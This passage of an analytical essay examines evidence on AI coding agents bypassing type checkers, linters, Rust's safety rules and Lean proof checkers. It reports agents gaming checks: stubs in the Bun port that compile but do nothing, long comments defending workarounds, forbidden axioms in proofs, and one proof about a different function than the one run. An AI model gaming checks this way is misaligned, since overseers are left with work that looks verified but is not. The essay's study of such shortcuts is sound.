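Testing the first prediction requires agents and people to do the same tasks, and no published study of dynamic types or suppressions appears to meet that condition. The closest is a TypeScript study by Lee and colleagues, which compared pull requests from agents and people and reported that agents are nine times as prone to use `any`. The agents in the sample did add more `any`, but the factor of nine is a poor measure of how readily an agent bypasses the type checker.

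### How the study chose its pull requests

The requests came from AIDev (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of activity on the code-sharing site GitHub that includes 932,791 requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The dataset also includes code changes and reviews for 33,596 of these requests, all from projects that more than 100 users have starred (GitHub's form of bookmarking). Lee and colleagues started with those 33,596, which cover all programming languages, and 5,080 human requests.

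| Stage | Agent requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 33,596 | 5,080 |
| After a text search for type-related changes | 1,083 | 655 |
| After a language model's review | 545 | 269 |

The text search looked for TypeScript files, type syntax in the changed lines, and words such as "nullable" in the description. OpenAI's gpt-4o then classified each remaining request by whether it changed types, and a second copy of the model checked the classification. The researchers tested both steps on 50 requests that they had labeled by hand. The search found 85% of the type-related ones. The language model made no mistakes, but with only 50 examples, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

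The sample therefore covers changes to types and may not resemble ordinary TypeScript work. The instructions to gpt-4o gave "converting from any to specific types" as an example of what to include, so requests that involve `any` were more likely to be selected.

Lee and colleagues may also have undercounted `any` in the human code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) reports that AIDev has no commit-level data for human pull requests, so Ogenrwot and Businge downloaded that data from GitHub before making their own comparison. Lee and colleagues don't mention doing this, so some of the human code may be missing from their count.

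### What "nine times" measures

The average agent request added 2.16 uses of `any` and the average human request added 0.24, which gives the ratio of nine. Lee and colleagues describe this as agents being nine times "more likely" to introduce `any`, but a ratio of averages isn't a ratio of likelihoods. These invented figures have the same averages:

| | 100 agent requests | 100 human requests |
|---|---|---|
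| Requests that add `any` | 12 | 8 |
| Uses of `any` in each of those | 18 | 3 |
| Average over all 100 | 2.16 | 0.24 |

Here an agent's request is only 1.5 times as likely as a person's to add `any` at all.

The real data probably have a similar shape. The study gives an effect size, Cohen's d, of 0.32, which is fairly small by the usual convention. Cohen's d is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual requests vary. The gap is 1.92, so the standard deviation is about 6. No request can add fewer than zero uses of `any`, so a spread that wide around such low averages means most requests added few or none while a few added a great many.

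But a few extreme requests can't explain the whole difference. The researchers also ran a test that uses only the ranking of the requests, so a request with 100 uses counts no more than any other at the top of the list. A difference as large as the one they found would arise by chance about twice in ten million tries.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used SonarQube, a tool that warns about likely bugs and poor style, to examine bug fixes by agents. Cursor's 40 fixes introduced an average of 8.3 new warnings each, but a single fix distorted that average by introducing 233 of the 331 warnings. The other 39 fixes averaged 2.5.

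### Size and type of task

Lee and colleagues didn't adjust their counts for the size of each change. Bogner and Merkel found about one written `any` per 100 lines. At that density, we would expect 2.16 uses in 216 lines of new code and 0.24 in 24 lines. If the agents' requests contained nine times as much new TypeScript as people's, the agents would have used `any` no more densely than people did.

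It isn't clear whether they did. Ogenrwot and Businge compared merged requests in all languages and found that the human ones were larger, though only slightly in added lines. If the TypeScript sample follows that pattern, adjusting for size would make the gap wider than nine. But the sample contains only requests that change types, and the agents' requests used about twice as many kinds of advanced type feature, which suggests they contained more type-related code.

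In their study of bug fixes, Cynthia and colleagues found that Copilot introduced 2.2 warnings per fix and Devin 1.0, but the differences among the five agents were no longer statistically significant once they divided the warnings by the number of lines changed. The study has no human group, so it can't show in which direction the same adjustment would change the TypeScript result.

The TypeScript study also didn't compare humans and agents on the same kinds of task. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, sorted pull requests in an earlier version of the dataset by purpose. New features made up 29% of pull requests by humans, 42% of Cursor's and 50% of Claude Code's. Routine maintenance and changes to build settings made up 22% of pull requests by humans but only 4% of Codex's. A new feature needs more new types than an update to a build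 script, so it offers more places to write `any`. These shares cover all languages, and the mix among type-related pull requests may differ.

### More of every type feature

Agents also used more of every advanced type feature that Lee and colleagues counted. Some of these features make checking stricter, but others, including type assertions and non-null assertions, bypass it. The table gives the average number of different features per request and the number of `any` types each agent added for every one it removed.

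| | Different features per request | `any` added per `any` removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6.74 | Between 1 and 2.34 |
| Cursor | 5.96 | 2.46 |
| Devin | 5.79 | Between 1 and 2.34 |
| Copilot | 5.57 | Under 1 |
| OpenAI Codex | 5.50 | 2.34 |
| People | 2.66 | – |

The effect size is 1.45 for the number of features and 0.32 for `any`, so the most consistent difference between the two groups is that the agents' requests contained a greater variety of type code, both good and bad.

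An agent that was only avoiding the type checker would have little reason to write more of the precise types too. The agents' requests may have been bigger, or agents may tend to use elaborate types. Either would produce some extra `any` even if agents were no more inclined than people to bypass checks. We can't correct for this by dividing nine by two, because the table counts the kinds of feature in each request, so any number of type assertions in one request counts as one.

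A better measure would be the share of all type annotations that are `any`. Without it, I don't think the data support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that agents prioritize successful compilation over sound types. They started with that hypothesis, and it may be correct, but agents could also produce the same counts by doing larger tasks.

Copilot was an exception because it removed more `any` types than it added. The kind of work it did may explain this better than its habits do. In Li and colleagues' 2025 data, bug fixes made up 42% of Copilot's requests and 27% of people's, and repairing a type often means replacing an `any`. Additions alone are also a poor measure of lost checking. If a request adds two `any` types and removes three, the checker covers more code than before, but the headline figure includes only the two additions. Moving a line that contains `any` also counts as an addition,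 since GitHub records a moved line as one removal and one addition.

### Old models and uncertain labels

The agents' requests in this study date from December 2024 to July 2025 and the human ones from January to June 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), which used the same dataset. The models behind these agents are well over a year out of date, and newer ones may use `any` more or less often.

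Some of the "human" code may also come from agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that pull requests from Claude Code and Codex, and most of those from Cursor, appear under the developer's own account. Researchers recognize them by other marks, such as the branch name or a line in the description. If a developer removes those marks, researchers will count the agent's pull request as human, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

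### Did reviewers prefer the agents' code?

Lee and colleagues report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' type-related requests and 25.3% of people's. They call this surprising, given the agents' greater use of `any`, and suggest that projects may be accumulating technical debt. But they also report that projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' requests and 2.6% of people's. If the remaining requests were still undecided, projects accepted a much larger share of people's decided requests than of the agents'. The lower part of the table gives figures from Li and colleagues' 2025 paper for all kinds of task.

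| | Accepted | Rejected | Neither | Accepted, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type-related requests** | | | | |
| Agents | 45.8% | 42.6% | 11.6% | 52% |
| People | 25.3% | 2.6% | 72.1% | 91% |
| **All tasks** | | | | |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 75% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 71% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 54% |
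| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 50% |
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 83% |

Among decided requests, then, people's succeeded more often in both samples. But the 91% comes from only about 75 requests, and the 72.1% in the "neither" column is suspicious because only 7.1% of human requests were undecided in the earlier data. Lee's team collected its data four months later, when reviewers had had longer to decide.

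Missing records may explain the 25.3% acceptance rate for human pull requests. Ogenrwot and Businge counted 5,081 merged pull requests in AIDev's human group, and Lee and colleagues started from 5,080. If Lee and colleagues unknowingly started from the merged pull requests, then projects had accepted all 269 human pull requests in the final sample, and the 25.3% would be a data error. The match could be a coincidence, and the few recorded rejections don't fit this explanation. Even so, the human acceptance rate is too doubtful to support any conclusion about reviewers.

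Acceptance rates also depend heavily on which pull requests a study leaves out. Copilot's rate was 33.0% among the type-related requests and 38.2% in the 2025 paper. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports 68.0% for Copilot, but it includes only closed requests that someone other than the creator had commented on, in projects with certain licenses. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 6,774 of 11,048 closed requests (61%) from all five agents were merged.

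None of these figures shows whether reviewers overlook `any`. For that, a study would have to compare similar requests with and without it.

### Counting agents' suppressions

No published study appears to count the suppressions that agents add in their ordinary work or compare them with people's. Lee and colleagues' nearest measure is their count of type assertions and non-null assertions, which has the same problems as their count of `any`.

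Studies of code quality don't measure suppressions, because they typically count only the warnings that a tool still reports. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) compared Pylint's warnings before and after agents refactored files, and found that 24% of the files ended up with more. Since Pylint doesn't normally report a warning that a comment has silenced, an agent that added such a comment would appear to have improved the code. SonarQube's counts also omit silenced warnings.

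The results suggest that agents often don't need to suppress warnings. Of the 322 merged requests, 129 introduced new Pylint warnings. Many of those projects may not run Pylint, and others may run it without blocking code that fails. An agent gains nothing by silencing a warning that doesn't block its code, so suppressions should be more common in projects that strictly enforce their rules.

The only direct count comes from an experiment in which agents had permission to suppress errors. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) used agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add type checking to two old JavaScript programs. The agents had to resolve each type error by adding or correcting annotations. If that was impossible without changing what the program did, they could add a suppression comment with an explanation. They also had to mark real bugs for a person to review. After every edit, a hook compared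 the resulting program with the original and alerted the agent to any change in behavior.

| Average of three runs | Larger program | Smaller program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 75,000 | 6,000 | 81,000 |
| Type errors at the start | 570 | 63 | 633 |
| Necessary suppressions | 327 | 56 | 383 |
| Avoidable suppressions | 26 | 0 | 26 |

Only 26 of the 409 suppressions (6%) were avoidable. In some of these, the agent silenced an error everywhere it appeared instead of once at its source. So a clear rule about when to suppress errors, along with a tool that enforces part of it, can apparently make it rare for an agent to bypass checks for convenience.

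However, the agents weren't allowed to fix bugs, so the "necessary" suppressions include some that a developer could have avoided by correcting the code. The agents resolved the other errors with annotations, and Pohle doesn't say how many of those were `any`, another escape hatch that the count leaves out. An experienced developer had previously needed a full working day for the task, which took the agents 20 minutes, but the paper doesn't say how many suppressions the developer used for comparison.

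Agents can also use configuration files to suppress errors. *Mid-Harness* (2026) includes a log from an agent whose tests were failing with a TypeScript error. One possible fix used a setting that doesn't exist, and another told the testing tool to ignore that error code. A second model scored the first option 3 and the second 9. Its written reasoning was about which setting would work, and it assumed that silencing the error was right. That assumption may have been reasonable, because the agent wasn't allowed to edit the test files and may have had no other way to make them pass. The bypass would then be necessary only because the task restricted which files the agent could edit.

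*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes a broader bypass. An agent's build settings failed with a newer version of Go. A later revision made the linter run fewer checks and let the build continue even if linting failed. This was meant to last only until someone could write a full fix.

### A programmer's experience

The main evidence on suppressions that agents add without permission is still the Haskell programmer's post, *LLMs Will Cheese Your Types*, which gives a rough estimate that 99% of them are shortcuts. The post mentions Claude Opus 4.8, so this experience is more recent than anything in AIDev.

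The post distinguishes how often an agent tries to bypass a check from how often it has a good reason to, since a simple count would combine the two. Fewer bypasses are not always better, because a person may struggle on without one that would have been justified, as the author admits to doing. The author's solution is to let only people add suppressions until agents' attempts are nearly always legitimate.

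The author rarely sees agents weaken the types of existing functions. More often, agents writing new code abandon a strict type that the plan called for. For example, the plan might specify a list type that can never be empty, but the agent uses an ordinary list and checks whether it is empty. If agents treat TypeScript the same way, most of their `any` types will be in new code. The type checker would then still cover the old code as well as before, but it would cover a shrinking share of the whole program. Comparing the code before and after the change wouldn't reveal the weakened type, because the stricter one existed only in the plan.

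We can't tell from the post how often agents suppress warnings for convenience. Its author prefers unusually strict types, and infuriating shortcuts are easier to remember than the times an agent fixed the code.

### Asking the agent to judge first

Pohle's 6% and the Haskell programmer's 99% contradict each other less than they seem to, because one figure is for agents that had a rule about when to suppress and the other is for agents that decided to suppress on their own. Pohle and the Haskell programmer also judged legitimacy by different standards.

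*CodeCureAgent* separates judging a warning from acting on it, which goes further than giving the agent a rule. One agent investigates a SonarQube warning and decides whether it is correct. It can search the code and read SonarQube's documentation for the warning, and it must explain its decision. A second agent then fixes the code if the warning was correct or suppresses the warning if it was false. Finally, a program builds the project, checks that the warning is gone and no new ones have appeared, and runs the tests.

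The first step is essential because the final checks, like a grader that permits `any`, accept both repairs and bypasses. An agent that had to pass only those checks could do so by suppressing every error.

The researchers tried the system on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects. It judged 30.4% of them to be false and produced a change that passed the final checks for 96.8%, at a cost of about three cents and four minutes per warning. The researchers then inspected 291 cases by hand, each involving a different SonarQube rule:

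| Result of the inspection | Share of 291 cases |
|---|---|
| The agent judged the warning correctly | 91.8% |
| The final change was correct | 86.3% |

If the system's own estimate of false warnings is accurate, an agent that called every warning correct would be right about 70% of the time, so 91.8% is a substantial improvement. But we can't tell from that figure how many of the suppressions were mistakes. The agent misjudged about 24 of the 291 warnings. If it called 30.4% of the 291 false, as it did in the full set, it suppressed about 88. Between 0 and 27% of those suppressions would then be unjustified, depending on how many of the 24 errors were correct warnings that it dismissed.

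## Unsafe blocks in Rust code written by agents

Lee and colleagues counted uses of `any` in hundreds of agents' pull requests. No similar count seems to exist for unsafe blocks, so the best evidence comes from one very large project. In May 2026, agents running Claude rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the fullest account. Sumner created Bun and supervised the agents, but isn't a neutral source, because Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and now employs Sumner and others on the team.

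### A faithful port

Zig leaves memory management to the programmer, as C does. Many of Bun's recent bugs came from using memory after freeing it, freeing it twice or forgetting to free it. The reason for the port to Rust was that safe Rust prevents the first two and frees most memory automatically.

Sumner decided against a redesign. The agents had to write Rust that looked like a mechanical translation of the Zig code, so that the team could still navigate the code. The plan was to reduce the unsafe code gradually after releasing the first Rust version.

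Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One wrote each piece of code, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed lines, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. After 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices, the Rust version passed Bun's tests on all six platforms, and Sumner merged it on May 14.

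*How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (michaellady, 2026) reports that Sumner read a lot of the code, but no person formally approved the pull request. The analysis comes from outside the company, though michaellady also used AI agents to research it.

### Thirteen thousand uses of `unsafe`

A week after the merge, Bun (2026) published an audit that counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. According to the audit, about 9,300 of them could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay unsafe. Bun labels the audit page as AI-generated.

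In July, Sumner reported about 13,000 `unsafe` keywords, covering about 27,000 of 780,000 lines. That is 3.5% of the lines, with about 17 keywords per 1,000 lines. Sumner adds that 78% of the blocks are a single line, typically one that calls a C library or uses a pointer from C++ code. If every keyword opens a block, the other 22% average about six lines each and contain over 60% of the unsafe lines.

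The code probably contains fewer than 13,365 unsafe blocks. According to a post in the forum thread *AI and Rust triggers*, a reader searched the code around the time of the merge for `unsafe {`, which opens a block, and found it on 10,428 lines. The audit's figure is close to Sumner's count of `unsafe` keywords, so it may include unsafe functions and other uses of the word.

The audit sorts the uses into 15 patterns. For the four largest, two classifiers independently judged individual cases, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements by reading the code. The figures for the other 11 are estimates. A case counted as removable only if safe code could no longer cause undefined behavior there in a released build. The 9,300 figure is a forecast, since nobody had yet rewritten that code and tested the result.

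By the strict definition, the 4,000 are necessary bypasses and the 9,300 are convenience bypasses. The agents didn't necessarily choose the 9,300 as shortcuts, because Sumner had asked for a faithful port, and redesigning the code to avoid unsafe operations would have ignored his instructions. We therefore can't tell from this case whether agents bypass checks more often than people. That comparison would require a team of people to port Bun under the same instructions.

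### What to compare Bun with

Bun is often compared with uv, a Python package manager written in Rust. devtake reports 73 unsafe blocks in about 350,000 lines for uv and 13,000 in 681,000 for Bun, and concludes that Bun has about 181 times the density. Those figures give a ratio of 92. The 181 is close to the ratio of the raw counts (13,000 / 73 = 178), so someone may have forgotten to divide by the number of lines.

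| | Uses of `unsafe` | Lines of Rust | Per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, July 2026 | About 13,000 | About 780,000 | 17 |
| Bun, if the audit's 9,300 were gone | About 4,000 | About 780,000 | 5 |
| uv | 73 | About 350,000 | 0.2 |

Even after the whole clean-up, Bun would have about 25 times uv's density. But the two programs do different work. Bun contains JavaScriptCore, the C++ engine that runs JavaScript in Safari, along with SQLite and several other C and C++ libraries, and calling any of them requires unsafe code.

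Other JavaScript runtimes are a better comparison, but a fair count depends on how each one divides its code into packages. Bun keeps the code that connects it to its JavaScript engine in the same project as everything else. According to the audit, Deno keeps that code in a separate package, and much of its runtime is written in TypeScript. Counting only Deno's main project would therefore leave out a lot of its unsafe code.

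The counts of human-written crates don't help much, because few published crates are anywhere near as large as Bun.

The most relevant comparison may be with the old Bun. Zig has no `unsafe` keyword, so a search of the original 535,000 lines would have found nothing, even though the compiler wasn't enforcing Rust's memory rules on any of them. Moving to Rust raised both the number of escape hatches and the checked share of the program from zero, as happens when a team moves from JavaScript to TypeScript and adds `any`.

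Piirainen argues in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the number of unsafe blocks suggests the rewrite didn't deliver the memory safety that justified it. The count alone can't show whether it did, because 96.5% of the lines are now outside unsafe code, but some of the safe functions are unsound. Repairing those functions is the first step in the audit's clean-up plan, and it wouldn't change the count.

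The port also created some faults by breaking one of Rust's rules. When a function holds a modifiable reference to an object, the Rust compiler assumes that nothing else will change that object, so the compiled program may reuse a value it read earlier. Some of the ported functions ran other code that did change the object. In one case, the compiled program could fail to detect that a connection had closed. An examination of the machine code during the port confirmed 23 such faults. Two days after the merge, michaellady found that all but one had been fixed.

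### No new count since July

The number of unsafe keywords barely changed between the audit in May (13,365) and Sumner's post in July ("about 13,000"). The difference is under 3% and could be just rounding. Agents had already worked on reducing unsafe code before the merge. One branch was named "unsafe-5k", which michaellady takes to mean a target of about 5,000 blocks. If so, the agents missed it by a wide margin.

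In July, Sumner still expected the number to fall as the team made the code more like ordinary Rust. The team planned to do this work after releasing Bun 1.4, so the lack of progress by July doesn't mean they had abandoned it. Bun 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, came out on August 20. Its release notes cover the rewrite in a few sentences, give no new count and refer readers to the July post. Willison (2026) also noticed that Bun played down the rewrite in the notes. Nobody appears to have published a later count, so it is unclear whether the promised reduction has happened.

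### Stubs that made the code compile

Once the agents had translated every file, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner set up a workflow to fix them, with the goal of getting every crate to compile. Some agents reached that goal by replacing the functions that had errors with *stubs*, which have the right name and types but don't do the work. A stub in the shop's program might look like this:

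```
fn total(prices: &[u32]) -> u32 {
    todo!()
}
```

The compiler accepts this function, but the program stops with an error if it calls `total`. The stub contains no unsafe code, so replacing a function full of unsafe blocks with a stub would improve the count.

The agents also began writing what Sumner calls suspiciously long comments to explain their workarounds. Sumner responded by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, because "the code is wrong — fix the code". Sumner reports that the stubs and the long comments stopped within a few hours of this one change to the prompt.

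The episode fits the premise that agents aim for visible success, which here meant code that compiled. But the agents could also have misunderstood and thought Sumner wanted stubs. People often use stubs temporarily in a large port, and "get all the crates to compile" doesn't rule them out. The port's own workflows used labeled placeholders for unfinished work. The long comments are harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because an agent that thought Sumner wanted stubs would have had little reason to defend its workarounds at length.

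The reviewers' new instruction raised the chance of detection in the decision rule. Because a long comment helps a reviewer find a workaround, the instruction could also have led agents to satisfy reviewers by shortening the comment and keeping the workaround. Sumner gives no before-and-after counts to show how often this happened.

There is some outside evidence that the stubs were removed, since michaellady found none of the labeled placeholders in the merged code. The tests made stubs hard to keep, because any test that called one would fail. On one Linux system, the suite made about 1.4 million separate comparisons. The last stubs may therefore have been removed because of the tests rather than the reviewers' rule.

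Sumner says that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests, but they did change some. One test requires Bun to report an error, rather than crash, when a file contains 25,000 tables nested inside one another. The Rust version used less memory per level and could read the whole file, so the test failed because the program had improved. Adjusting such a test is reasonable, but a reviewer has to know the reason for the change to distinguish it from cheating.

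At least one temporary value survived the merge. Bun stores long filenames in a list made up of blocks, and the Zig code gave each block room for 2,048 names. An agent used 64 as a placeholder, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. This cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded. It also exposed a mistake copied from the Zig code, which let the program go one position past the end of a list. Rust's range check stopped the program there. The macOS and Linux builds of the Zig version lacked that check and could have written past the end of the list.

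An unenforced rule seems to have fared worse than the one the reviewers applied. The porting guide told agents to end every Rust file with a status note, but michaellady reports that only one of 1,448 files still had one after the merge, and attributes this to the lack of an automatic check. The team deleted the porting guide itself just before the merge, so someone may also have removed the notes on purpose once they were no longer needed.

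### When no safe translation works

Bun's agents could use unsafe code whenever a faithful translation needed it. Systems that translate C to Rust vary in how they handle unsafe code. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) presents an Intel system that forbids it in the translated modules. *Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst) presents ACTOR, which lets an agent decide how to translate, then has it test the result against the C program. *C2SAFERRUST* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) starts with a mechanical translation that is almost entirely unsafe and uses a language model to make it safer piece by piece.

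| | Success | Unsafe code left | When no safe version works |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEAS | 70 or 75 of 80 projects, depending on the model | None in the translated modules | It stops and outputs the translation so far |
| ACTOR, where C programs must be able to call the Rust code | 244 to 325 of 338 cases | 39 to 53% of lines | The agent uses unsafe code |
| ACTOR, where they needn't | 56 of 87 projects, or 82 if the agent sees the tests | 1% of lines | The agent uses unsafe code |
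| C2SaferRust | All 7 programs still pass their tests | 77% of the original unsafe lines | It restores the unsafe original after five failed attempts |

The success rates aren't directly comparable because the programs, tests and models differ. IDEAS also received feedback from the tests while translating, whereas ACTOR's tests were hidden except where noted in the table.

### What a ban on unsafe code costs

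IDEAS gives the language model one function, data structure or global variable to translate at a time. A line at the top of each module makes the compiler reject any unsafe code, and IDEAS retries each translation until it compiles or the attempts run out. Ordinary software chooses what to translate next, so the model has much less freedom than a coding agent.

The ban rarely kept IDEAS from producing working translations of the 80 projects, which have between 150 and 3,000 lines each. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its translations passed every test for 73 projects when it got no feedback from the tests, and for 75 when it did. These projects probably overlap with a group in ACTOR's benchmark, where the version of ACTOR using Claude Code passed 79 of 86 cases but wrote a lot of unsafe code. However, IDEAS keeps some unsafe code in separate wrappers that let C programs call the translated functions.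 The wrappers aren't part of the final safe translation, but a team that still needs to connect it to C code has to keep them.

In a larger experiment, Arvinte and Cornelius used IDEAS with Claude Opus 4.6 to translate a command-line program built on libgit2, a library for the version-control tool Git. They deliberately gave IDEAS no tests. It turned 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe blocks, and no piece failed more than four times in a row before it compiled. But the `git blame` command crashed as soon as it started, and several file-handling functions were stubs.

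So although every piece eventually compiled, the model may not have found a safe version of each one. As Arvinte and Cornelius point out, the only feedback came from the compiler, which accepts stubs. Repairing the program took about $6.50 of further AI use and eight hours of a person's time. After that, the benchmark script ran without crashing and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own code.

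Judging agents' work only by whether it compiles may be enough to make them write stubs, even without a ban on unsafe code. Bun's agents were free to use unsafe code and still wrote stubs. So the stubs written under the ban don't clearly support the prediction that a ban shifts agents to other workarounds. To separate the two causes, someone would have to run IDEAS on the same program without the ban.

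### How the task changes the amount of unsafe code

ACTOR's results show that the amount of unsafe code can depend heavily on the task. About half of the lines were unsafe in one benchmark, where C programs must be able to call the Rust translation exactly as they called the original. Only about 1% were unsafe in the other, where the translation follows a ready-made Rust interface and has no link to C. The programs also differ, but Schesch and Ernst attribute most of the unsafe code in the first benchmark to the link with C. This supports the idea that whoever sets the task partly decides whether an escape hatch is necessary.

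Schesch and Ernst also write that one line in four is unsafe, but this doesn't match their results table. The table lists 14,791 unsafe constructs in 56,258 lines, or about one for every four lines, so they may have confused the number of constructs per line with the share of lines inside unsafe code.

They ran ACTOR with three coding agents: Kiro, Claude Code and Codex. The 338 cases include 128 configurations of a single program, SPHINCS+, which creates digital signatures, so that program has a large effect on the totals:

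| Agent | SPHINCS+ cases passed | Unsafe lines in SPHINCS+ | Other cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | 128 of 128 | 64% | 197 of 210 |
| Claude Code | 116 of 128 | 25% | 203 of 210 |
| Codex | 44 of 128 | 6% | 200 of 210 |

Outside SPHINCS+, the three agents did about equally well. In SPHINCS+, the version with the least unsafe code passed the fewest tests. Claude Code's 12 failures arose because its safer-looking code copied only part of some data, such as 16 of 32 bytes. Kiro's program bypassed the safety checks by passing a raw pointer to the data, which made all the bytes available and gave the right answer. Codex's failures came instead from reproducing only one of the program's methods for computing hashes, so the table doesn't show that avoiding unsafe code generally makes programs worse.

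### Starting from unsafe code

C2SaferRust always has a working program to go back to. It breaks the unsafe translation into pieces of up to 150 lines and asks a model to rewrite each one. If the rewritten piece doesn't compile or the program fails its tests, the model gets the error message and tries again. After five failures, C2SaferRust restores the original piece. An agent in this system gains nothing from a stub that the tests can detect, and one difficult function doesn't stop the rest of the translation.

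The drawback is that much of the code remains unsafe. In seven standard Unix programs, such as `cat` and `tail`, the number of unsafe lines fell from 50,668 to 38,947. C2SaferRust doesn't translate data structures or replace calls to C functions, and leaving these in place forces other code to stay unsafe. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than current models.

C2SaferRust did more harm when Schesch and Ernst ran it on their own benchmark. The mechanical translation passed 204 of the 338 cases, with 70% of its lines unsafe. C2SaferRust reduced the unsafe share to 59%, but the resulting code passed only 154 cases. In many of the failures, the model had replaced a C-style type in a function's interface with a safer Rust type, so C programs could no longer call the function. Reverting to the original code prevents such failures only if the available tests detect them.

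Nitin and colleagues' data raise a similar concern. The tests for their seven programs reach only 314 of 1,210 functions. The number of unsafe lines fell by 13% in those functions and by 36% in the functions that no test reached. Some rewrites of the untested functions may have been kept because no test checked whether they worked. But the untested functions were much shorter, with about 24 unsafe lines each compared with 93 in the tested ones, and the researchers found that the model had more success with short functions.

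## Unproved assumptions in proofs written by agents

The agents in the Bun port could get stubs past the compiler. A proof checker also verifies what a function does, but an agent can still get past it by assuming a claim without proving it (`sorry` in Lean, `assume` in Verus).

Checkers allow assumptions partly because they cannot check some facts. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) gives the behavior of hardware and outside libraries as examples. Assumptions also help with unfinished work. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) instructs its agent to sketch a proof, mark each step with `sorry`, and then prove the steps one at a time, compiling after each so that it is always clear which step is failing. The finished proof must not contain any `sorry`.

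An assumption that stays in the finished proof can make it worthless. Here is a "proof" that the shop never gets a bill wrong:

```
1. Assume that 0 = 1.
2. Multiply both sides by the error in any bill: 0 = the error.
3. So no bill contains an error.
```

Lines 2 and 3 are valid steps, and only the assumption is false. The same assumption can be used to prove that every bill is too high by 10 (by multiplying both sides by the error minus 10), so the proof is no evidence about the shop's program. A true assumption is less harmful, but the result is only as certain as the assumption.

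Verus reports a proof that relies on `assume` as verified, with no errors. Lean normally warns about `sorry`, and it can list every *axiom*, or statement accepted without proof, that a theorem depends on, but someone has to check that list. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) points out that neither an agent's claim that a proof is complete nor a successful compilation shows that it is.

### Proving whole programs in Lean

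*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 programs translated into Lean, 30 of them from Python, with 2,705 specifications to prove. Agents had 90 minutes per program. In one mode, they wrote the code and proved that it met the specifications. In the other, they wrote only the proofs, for existing code. Each cell of the table gives the result for code and proof first, then for proof only.

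| Model | Programs fully proved (of 43) | Specifications proved (of 2,705) | Proved in base58 (of 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 / 25 | 87% / 86% | 25 / 20 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 / 6 | 65% / 60% | 19 / 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 / 10 | 60% / 73% | 0 / 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 / 2 | 47% / 46% | 6 / 11 |

The grader starts from a clean copy of the project and adds only the parts that agents may edit, which undoes any change to the specifications. It then lists the axioms each theorem depends on and accepts only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. A theorem that depends on `sorry` fails as unfinished, while one that depends on any other nonstandard axiom fails under a separate label. The labels distinguish an agent that left a visible gap from one that completed a proof in a way the rules forbid.

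The last column of the table covers base58, a library that writes data as text using 58 characters. When GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort wrote both the code and the proofs, it proved 25 of the 53 specifications, and the other 28 failed because of an extra axiom. For example, the agent needed to prove that turning any number from 0 to 57 into its character and back gives the same number. This is true, but the agent proved it with `native_decide`, a Lean command that compiles a test of all 58 cases and runs it. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of an ordinary proof, doesn't check that computation, so Lean records an axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recommends strict checking of axioms and describes a checker from the Lean community that also disallows this command.

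Many of these bypasses were avoidable. Only 11 of the 53 base58 specifications were never proved by any model in either mode, so other runs must have proved 17 of the 28 without the extra axiom, though sometimes for different code. The grader rejected another 39 base58 proofs for extra axioms, all from GPT-5.5's other settings and Sonnet 5. Opus 4.8 had no such rejections because it hadn't attempted the base58 specifications it failed to prove.

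Extra axioms account for 368 of about 7,500 failures (5%) across all the models and both modes. The best model, GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, used forbidden shortcuts more often than Opus 4.8 did. Of the specifications each model failed to prove, Ye and colleagues' grader rejected about 14% of GPT-5.5's for cheating and 21 of Opus 4.8's 1,830 (1%) for extra axioms. This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is more inclined to take shortcuts, because Opus 4.8 usually ran out of time before writing any proof for the specifications it failed.

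Checking axioms doesn't catch everything either. During development, Ye and colleagues found a submission that proved its theorems about one function but ran another. It used no extra axiom and gave the right output on 20,440 test cases. The grader now rejects the Lean feature that made this possible.

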